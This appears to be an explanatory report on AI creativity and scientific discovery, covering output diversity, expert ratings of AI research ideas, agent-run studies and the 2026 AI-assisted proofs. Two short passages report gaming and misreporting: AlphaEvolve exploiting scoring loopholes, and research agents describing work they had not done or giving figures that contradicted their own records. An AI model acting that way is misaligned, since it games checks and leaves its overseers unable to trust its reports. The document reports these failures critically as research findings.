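Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the pools of people who had used AI for ideas. Claude's was the most diverse simulated pool, with 75.3% of the diversity of the people who worked without AI. Diversity here is one minus similarity, about 0.44 for Claude and 0.59 for the people. None of the three models was among the most capable by the end of 2026, so the figure may not hold for the most capable current models.

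Mixing models from different companies may not add much variety, because their answers are often similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and compared their answers using embeddings. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

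*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarity figures mean little without a comparison. Two mottos about wealth will resemble each other whoever writes them. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their similarity was above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Pairs in the earlier study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of their similarity. But that study included no human answers, so it could not show that people would have been more varied.

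The same critique confirms that one idea dominates the models' metaphors about time. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics tested, so this result overstates how similar the models' metaphors are in general.

A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added the missing comparison with people, using 23 models and 13 languages. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Asking a different model therefore gives more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking different people.

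### Why the answers are so similar

One likely cause is shared training data. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, and some also use text written by other models, which could pass on those models' patterns. Jiang and colleagues suggest both explanations but note that the companies keep the details secret.

Another likely cause is tuning to human preferences. After pretraining, developers show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and train the model to produce answers that would earn a high predicted rating, or reward. In a standard version of this method, the ideal result is

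new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β controls how far tuning can move the model from its starting point. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. Raters like the river slightly more, so its reward is 1 and the others' is 0. With β at 0.5, the river's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share of the answers rises from 50% to 88%. A mild preference has almost eliminated the alternatives, even though no rater thought they were bad.

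Raters' tastes may add to the effect. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that people tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, so tuning rewards the typical answer. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that tuning models on human feedback substantially reduced the variety of their output compared with training only on example answers.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* argues that neither English-centred data nor preference tuning can be the only cause, because the similarity appears in every language tested. This is good evidence against English-centred data as the only cause, but weaker evidence against tuning, which can affect a model's answers in all its languages at once.

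### Temperature, personas and prompts

The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, T, which controls how random a model's choices are. The model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, making the least likely token about three times as likely as before.

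A higher temperature affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing some. This hardly matters for a list of ten unrelated words, and a higher temperature raised GPT-4's DAT scores in the study of 100,000 people. It made no significant difference to the haikus' scores. Nakajima and colleagues found that a higher temperature raised DAT scores for some families of models and lowered them for others.

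Dong and Yakura raised the temperature as high as 2 for two of their three models. Average similarity fell to about 0.50 and then leveled off, still above the roughly 0.46 of the least diverse human pool. Only GPT-4o mini's similarity fell further, at the maximum setting, where about one in seven words of its output was gibberish.

Giving a model different personas adds less variety than one might expect, because the same model still does the writing. A persona might specify that a writer is 52 and grew up speaking Polish, but it leaves out experiences such as the classes they sat through and the meals that made them ill, so the model fills those in with typical ones. Prompting the personas of non-native speakers to write in their first language and then translate added some variety. Similarity within GPT-4o mini's pool fell from 0.70 to 0.61, and Claude's pool reached 0.53. Both pools were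 still less diverse than any human pool.

Changing the prompt may work better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased the measured diversity of models' answers. The models' metaphors for time suggest one reason. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model listed several metaphors instead of giving one. The models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in these lists. So the models could produce less obvious comparisons, but rarely chose one when they gave a single answer.

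The simulated writers in the metaphor experiment worked separately, as the human writers did, so they had no way to avoid repeating one another. A model that writes a hundred metaphors in one session can use its earlier answers to avoid repetition. That might narrow the gap with a human crowd, but Schaeffer and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they could not measure by how much.

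## Do experts find AI research ideas new and good?

Unlike a metaphor, a research idea has to work as well as please its readers. Specialists can tell whether someone has already tried an idea and can guess whether it would succeed, but the surest test is to carry it out. Few studies have done this, because even a modest idea takes a researcher weeks to test.

### Proposals on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from experts and a language model. All the ideas were for better ways to prompt language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. The team paid 49 researchers, mostly doctoral students, $300 each to write one proposal within ten days. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024, write proposals on the same topics using summaries of related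 papers.

The human and AI proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to pick out the AI proposals were right only half the time. A group of 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each proposal came from. They rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated the AI proposals as slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm that difference.

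The study compared one idea from each person with the best of the model's ideas, which were drawn from 4,000 short ones on each topic. Only about 5% of these, or 200 per topic, remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The model had repeated itself even though its prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas, with an instruction to avoid them.

### Carrying the ideas out

For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results as a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed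 the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table shows average scores for the same 43 ideas on a scale of 1 to 10. Before the project, reviewers scored "effectiveness" by how well they expected the method to work, and afterwards by how well it had worked.

| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
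| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first, but lower on all four by the end. Their scores fell much more than those of the human ideas, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the human ideas were better in the end is weaker. They have a clear lead on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but each project had several reviews, which are not independent. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, the final differences are small enough to be due to chance.

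Researchers given human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, compared with 94 hours for those given AI ideas, which may explain a little of the gap. But reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the original idea, so careless work on the AI ideas is an unlikely cause.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain than the fall in effectiveness scores, because trying an idea does not make it less new. Either the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas' novelty, perhaps because short proposals gave them little information, or disappointing results made the second group harsher about everything. In either case, something other than novelty affected the scores. Scores before and after the project were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the second group less.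 A high rating for a written proposal is therefore poor evidence that an AI idea is good, and the 2024 result should count only as a finding about first impressions.

Both studies used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now more than two years old, and covered a kind of research that is unusually cheap to do. They remain the main evidence on what happens when experts carry out a model's ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 survey, still relies on them.

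### Scientists judge ideas drawn from their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, covered far more people and fields but did not carry out any of the ideas. The team, led by Honglin Bao and James Evans at the University of Chicago, started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. Then 26 language models from eight companies proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

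The researchers asked the papers' authors to rate five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to pursue each one. In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

These scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew that AI had written them, so the survey can't show whether the models' ideas were better or worse than human ones. It is more useful for comparing fields and kinds of idea. For example, scores were lowest in the social sciences, though the differences between fields were small.

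The team also compared the texts of the human and AI hypotheses. The 19 models that answer straight away tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The other seven, reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses as varied as the authors' own. Earlier models did worse with metaphors. But each model gave only as many hypotheses as the authors had, so the test does not show whether reasoning models would avoid repetition over thousands of ideas.

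All 26 models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that something expected will not happen, for instance that a drug has no effect on memory. Scientists proposed one in only 0.8% of the papers, but the models produced far fewer. For 90.6% of the papers that had a null hypothesis, no model proposed one.

Models probably propose few null hypotheses because journals publish few negative results, so their training data contains few. Bao and colleagues also considered whether tuning to human preferences makes models too agreeable to predict a failure, but models without that tuning did not consistently propose more nulls. The human researchers had an advantage, since some would have seen early results that suggested no effect. Null hypotheses are so rare that leaving them out hardly changes the average quality of a model's ideas. But the omission could hold back a field that has spent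 years on an effect that doesn't exist, where the most useful idea may be the null hypothesis.

### Does a liking for familiar ideas bias the ratings?

Scientists were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled their own. When the embedding similarity between the two hypotheses rose by 0.1, the probability rating rose by about 0.34 points on a nine-point scale and the novelty rating fell by about 0.32.

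Some of this preference may be sound judgement. The authors had chosen their hypotheses after long work on the problem, so an AI hypothesis close to theirs may well have been more likely to be true. Their lower novelty ratings also make sense, since they had already had similar ideas. The preference is more worrying in the ratings of how willing the scientists were to pursue an idea, because a model that proposed something good but unfamiliar would score lower than one that guessed what the author already thought.

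This bias would distort a comparison between models more than it distorts the finding about null hypotheses, which came from the texts rather than from ratings. It also affects which ideas people take up. When scientists decided how willing they were to pursue an idea, its probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty, so they might choose a model's safest ideas even if it also produced surprising ones.

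Highly cited scientists were less willing than other scientists to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. They may have had enough ideas of their own, or they may have disliked the source. Si's reviewers could not have disliked the source, because they did not know it.

### Agents that carry out whole studies

Since at least 2024, researchers have also let AI agents choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper. Judges can then examine results as well as ideas, but a weak paper may come from a poor idea or from poor work on a good one.

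The largest such experiment is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open-weight language models, and reviewed one another's work.

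Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that AI agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. In the first of the two comparisons behind this finding, two of Google's Gemini models, not human experts, rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agent papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which ran a structured system for replicating results.

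The 0.39-point gap is small, but using AI judges may have made it smaller. In a study by Bao and colleagues, AI judges rated AI hypotheses as clearly more novel than those of human authors. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36. If the judges in the agent study had a similar bias, human experts would have seen a larger gap.

The second comparison looks much worse for the agents. It compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills) with 166 papers on the same subject from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, and 76% offered a solution that beat the best existing one. For the agent studies, the figures were 20% and 11%. The agents mostly diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

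But conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty, and nobody had selected the agent studies this way. A fairer test would include human papers that the conferences rejected. The difference would probably shrink but is unlikely to disappear, since not all the preprints in the first comparison had passed such a selection, and they still scored higher for novelty.

The agents also readily reported negative results, and only 22.6% of their studies supported the main hypothesis. This is consistent with the shortage of null hypotheses, because an agent can predict an effect, fail to find it and report the failure. The agents were worse at interpreting such failures. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated the lack of a clear effect as proof that there was none, when the experiment might just have been too small.

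Human experts have been harsher than the Gemini judges. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports that one scientist at a 2025 conference for research by AI agents found the papers technically correct, "but they were neither interesting nor important". Yet one of the conference's three top papers grew out of an idea ChatGPT proposed when an engineer asked it for topics related to a job marketplace. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on the same open problems as two human teams. The agent did a lot of engineering, but neither of its two papers made real progress, and experts rejected both.

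Some of these failures have little to do with ideas, since agents also fall short when scientists supply the ideas. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at American national laboratories, who each provided an unpublished research direction and the conditions a good paper on it would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave figures that contradicted its own records.

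### Picking the good ideas

A model that can produce thousands of ideas is most useful if a person or program can pick out the best ones, which is a different skill from generating them. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own ideas, and one of the researchers separately picked the best 49 from the same pool. Only 17 of those 49 were also among the model's choices.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill on AI safety research. A computer can't check a safety proposal the way it can check a mathematical proof, so the test uses experts' preferences as the right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after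 the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

To estimate how well people would do, the team compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not been part of the same discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the worst matched them 41% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

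A score from so few pairs is imprecise. For a model that guesses, the standard deviation is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points, so guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was at the very edge of that range. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

The models struggled partly because they used the wrong criterion. Each proposal answered a question, and both the researchers and the models were instructed not to judge a proposal by how directly it did so. The models often did this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. On 18 such pairs, Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised the models' scores by 17 percentage points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, much closer to the human figure. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the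 order of the two proposals was reversed.

The human standard is less reliable than 77% suggests. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The test includes only cases where experts have clear preferences, and in ordinary cases they might judge no better than the models. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals either, and Si and colleagues' second study showed how much expert opinion can change when someone does.

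In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) judged AI models' research ideas against later publications instead of experts' opinions. They gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This standard penalises originality, though, because a brilliant proposal that no human thought of would count as a miss.

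Some developers already use AI models as judges. Google's ScientistTwo, a team of agents, wrote papers that scored higher than human papers accepted at leading conferences, but Torres (2026) points out in *No. 027* that the reviewers were also AI. Such scores are hard to trust because AI judges favour AI ideas when rating novelty. The AI judges in Bao and colleagues' study also gave nearly every idea a fairly good score, while scientists gave weak ideas low scores.

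Models can learn to judge ideas more like scientists do. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on scientists' ratings from their survey. Given two hypotheses, a version trained on biology picked the one a scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time. By comparison, pairs of reviewers at academic conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, although they were judging whole papers rather than single hypotheses. A model trained this way learns scientists' current preferences, including their preference for ideas close to their own.

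## Has AI made discoveries that needed new ideas?

Expert ratings are a poor guide to untested ideas, but a correct proof of a theorem that people had failed to prove for decades is hard to dispute. AI systems produced several such proofs in 2026. The proofs may not have needed new ideas, because some hard problems can be solved with known methods once someone has time to find the right combination.

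### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden's *Creativity and artificial intelligence* distinguishes three ways of having a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in Yudkowsky's example of the honeycomb dam. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, geometers accepted for about two thousand years Euclid's assumption that only one line through a given point runs parallel to another line. In the nineteenth century, a few geometers dropped it and found new geometries, which Einstein later needed for his theory of gravity.

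Exploration is not a lesser kind of creativity. In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy reports Boden's view that it accounts for 97% of human creativity, and adds that computers excel at it. Whether an idea counts as exploring or transforming a space also depends on how broadly the space is defined. A geometer who drops Euclid's assumption leaves Euclidean geometry but is still exploring the larger space of possible axioms. The three kinds are therefore most useful for asking how far an idea was from what experts were already trying.

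In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) treats whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. It is easier to determine whether a program has produced something new and useful.

### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move so unusual, move 37, that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

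One of AlphaGo's networks had learned from human games to predict what a person would play. After the game, the project's leader, David Silver, looked up the probability this network gave to a human playing move 37, which was one in ten thousand. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search found that the move led to better positions than the moves people usually play.

The chess writer Albert Silver argues in *Machine creativity* (2016) that creativity requires intent. Someone who unknowingly breaks a rule of grammar has made a mistake, and for the same reason he does not count the strange moves of ordinary chess engines as creative. He makes an exception for AlphaGo because it had a model of normal human play and departed from it. But AlphaGo used that model to decide which moves to examine first. Nothing in the program rewarded originality, and it would have picked move 37 at least as readily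 if every professional played it.

The figure of one in ten thousand measures how surprising move 37 was. Most moves that surprising are blunders, and this one was remarkable because it was also good. People can also find moves that are both surprising and good. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same probability for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win of the match.

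Move 37 is a clear case of exploration, since the rules and the goal of Go stayed the same. Hassabis calls it a glimpse of what AI might do, and says true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo could not have done that, because it could only output Go moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

One brilliant move might be a lucky result of calculation, with no reusable general idea behind it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for reusable ideas in AlphaZero, the program that learned chess from the rules alone.

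AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that were stronger in the lines of play AlphaZero chose than in the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones.

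The team made puzzles from positions that illustrated the patterns that passed, and gave them to four grandmasters. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, these were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the second set.

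The later version of the study, by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), calls the human experiment preliminary. It had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, it is the best evidence that a narrow system can contain ideas that the strongest human players don't know but can learn. AlphaZero could not have passed the ideas on by itself, because people had to find the patterns, choose the examples and work out what the moves had in common.

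### Programs that write programs

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, searches for new mathematics by having a language model write short programs and another program score them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, applies it to the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, without including three that form a line. Three points form a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in each dimension.

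People write a scoring program, which counts the chosen points and rejects any set that contains a line. They also write a skeleton program that adds points one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any point that would complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities.

The starting function gives every point the same priority, so the skeleton takes the points in order. On a 3×3 grid it takes (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2) because that would complete a line, and then takes (1,0) and (1,1). Every remaining point would complete a line, so it stops at four points, which is the maximum. In three dimensions the same function finds 8 points, where the maximum is 9, and in eight dimensions it finds only 256.

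FunSearch improves the function by repeating one cycle. It picks two earlier functions, favouring short ones with high scores, and gives them to the language model in order of score. The model writes a function that might come next in the series. The scoring program runs the new function, discards it if it fails and stores it if it works. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of functions and periodically replaces the worst half of the populations with copies of good functions from the others.

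After about a million attempts, FunSearch produced a function that found 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. The language model had no special training on the problem. On a related problem, the researchers read the winning function, noticed that it treated the coordinates very symmetrically, and used that symmetry to get a better result than FunSearch had found on its own.

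AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, works the same way but rewrites whole files of code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave it 67 problems from the mathematical literature. It matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several. On one problem, about constructing small sets of points, it did poorly until the researchers mentioned that a smaller set was possible, without saying how to build one. It then improved immediately and eventually found several sets of about that size.

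AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes. For example, if the scoring program checked a condition at only some points, AlphaEvolve could find an answer that broke the condition elsewhere. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it excels at producing results "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had had time to find, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs deep new insight. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve therefore mainly explore spaces that people have defined for them.

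### The proofs of 2026

General-purpose models then solved problems that mathematicians had expected to need deep insight.

| Problem | Who posed it | Who proved it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | OpenAI's agents, September |
| Local smoothing conjecture | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | OpenAI's models, October |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, 2009 | Physical Superintelligence's AI system, November |
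| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge with AI, November |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Open since Volker Strassen's work of 1969 | OpenAI's models, November |

The local smoothing conjecture limits how sharply waves can focus. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had put it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

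The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Smaller reductions are still possible, such as to the square root of the number of reads. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a start-up's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson says experts have since gone through the proof and understood it.

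The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3, so doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by 2³, or 8. Strassen cut the exponent to 2.81, and later work brought it down to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25, which means doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8. The models could not have reached this result by repeating the answer many researchers expected.

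The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread, is harder to classify. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a Lean proof on 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked that day's results by how well mathematicians had digested them and put Riemann last. Until mathematicians have digested the proof, nobody can say how much of its reasoning is new.

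### How a fluid can reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Viscosity, the friction within a fluid, works against blowup by smoothing out sudden changes. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, and researchers often test ideas on them first.

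In August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge proved, with extensive help from AI models, that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) explains that the strategy is to start with a large, slow flow and add a small, fine ripple. The slow flow makes the ripple grow exponentially until it dominates, and the ripple then amplifies an even finer one.

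A simplified example shows how infinitely many ripples can fit into a finite time. Suppose each ripple is twice as fast and half as wide as the one before, and takes half as long to grow. If the first takes one second, they all take 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two seconds, while the speed grows without limit. The total energy stays finite because each ripple has four times the energy per unit of volume but an eighth of the volume, so it has half the energy of the one before.

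In this example, each ripple needs four times the acceleration of the last because it gains twice the speed in half the time. If an outside force supplied that acceleration, the force would also have to become infinite, and the blowup would prove nothing about the fluid. The fluid's own motion therefore has to supply nearly all of the acceleration.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, invented this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, written when most researchers relied on computer simulations. By 2023 the pair had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too rough. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with the AI models, made the force smooth, which the two inventors had not managed. In Boden's terms, humans changed the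 approach and the AI contributed by exploring it much further.

OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), also has to overcome viscosity. It describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches thin, spinning faster as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations, including acceleration and viscosity, grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains, as if a bill grew to £1,000,000 while a refund grew to £999,999, leaving £1 to pay.

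About 10,000 agents, copies of one model working at the same time, found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff helped direct the work. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, with some trying to prove that blowup is impossible and others that it happens. When about 100 agents unexpectedly proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others.

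Quanta reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published results on this route had depended on a force, so the Euler proof without one is harder to describe as finishing their programme. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge, again with heavy use of AI, released a proof that Navier–Stokes can also blow up without a force, and with Matei Coiculescu they released a human-readable proof for Euler.

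### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes?

OpenAI announced its result on 8 September, about 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge announced theirs. Buckmaster says OpenAI began work only after hearing of their progress. He thinks that a model given only the problem statement would not find the route through a smooth force within days, and that almost nobody else was pursuing that route. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts and is not accusing anyone.

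OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says the rumour was that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published, and that it tried every version of the problem, with and without a force. It acknowledges that the pair were first to obtain the Euler result with a force. In its announcement, OpenAI admits that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports a firmer denial, that prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

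Outsiders cannot check either account without OpenAI's training records. If the model had learned from the drafts, some of its apparently original ideas would have come from them. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so OpenAI's agents would still have had to go well beyond that proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

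### High-ranking curves and a new enzyme

Other results of 2026 look more like pure exploration. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) presents the race as a sign of what AI still cannot do. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit, and finding one more record curve can't answer that.

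In biology, Anthropic said in September that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system does.

Credit for the enzyme is also in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Two groups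 searching the same databases could also have found the same enzymes independently, in which case the discovery was real but close to what specialists were already finding.

### Who asked the questions?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued in 2014 that humans had an advantage partly because machines answer questions but do not pose them. The proofs of 2026 fit that claim. People posed all five problems, most of them decades earlier, and decided which ones were worth the computing power. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's 67 problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's users have to write a statement of the problem and a program that scores the answers. They often work out what they want to ask only after seeing the first results, so AlphaEvolve's answers help shape the question, although the system doesn't choose it.

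In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti, a program that made conjectures that experts took up. The conjectures were about graphs, which are networks of points and links. Graffiti calculated many properties of a set of graphs, looked for one property that was never larger than another, and proposed that this held for every graph.

One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest group of points with no direct links between them. If A knows B and B knows C, but A doesn't know C, the distances between the three people are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33. The largest group of strangers is A and C, a group of two, so the conjecture holds in this case. Fan Chung, a leading graph theorist, proved the conjecture in 1988.

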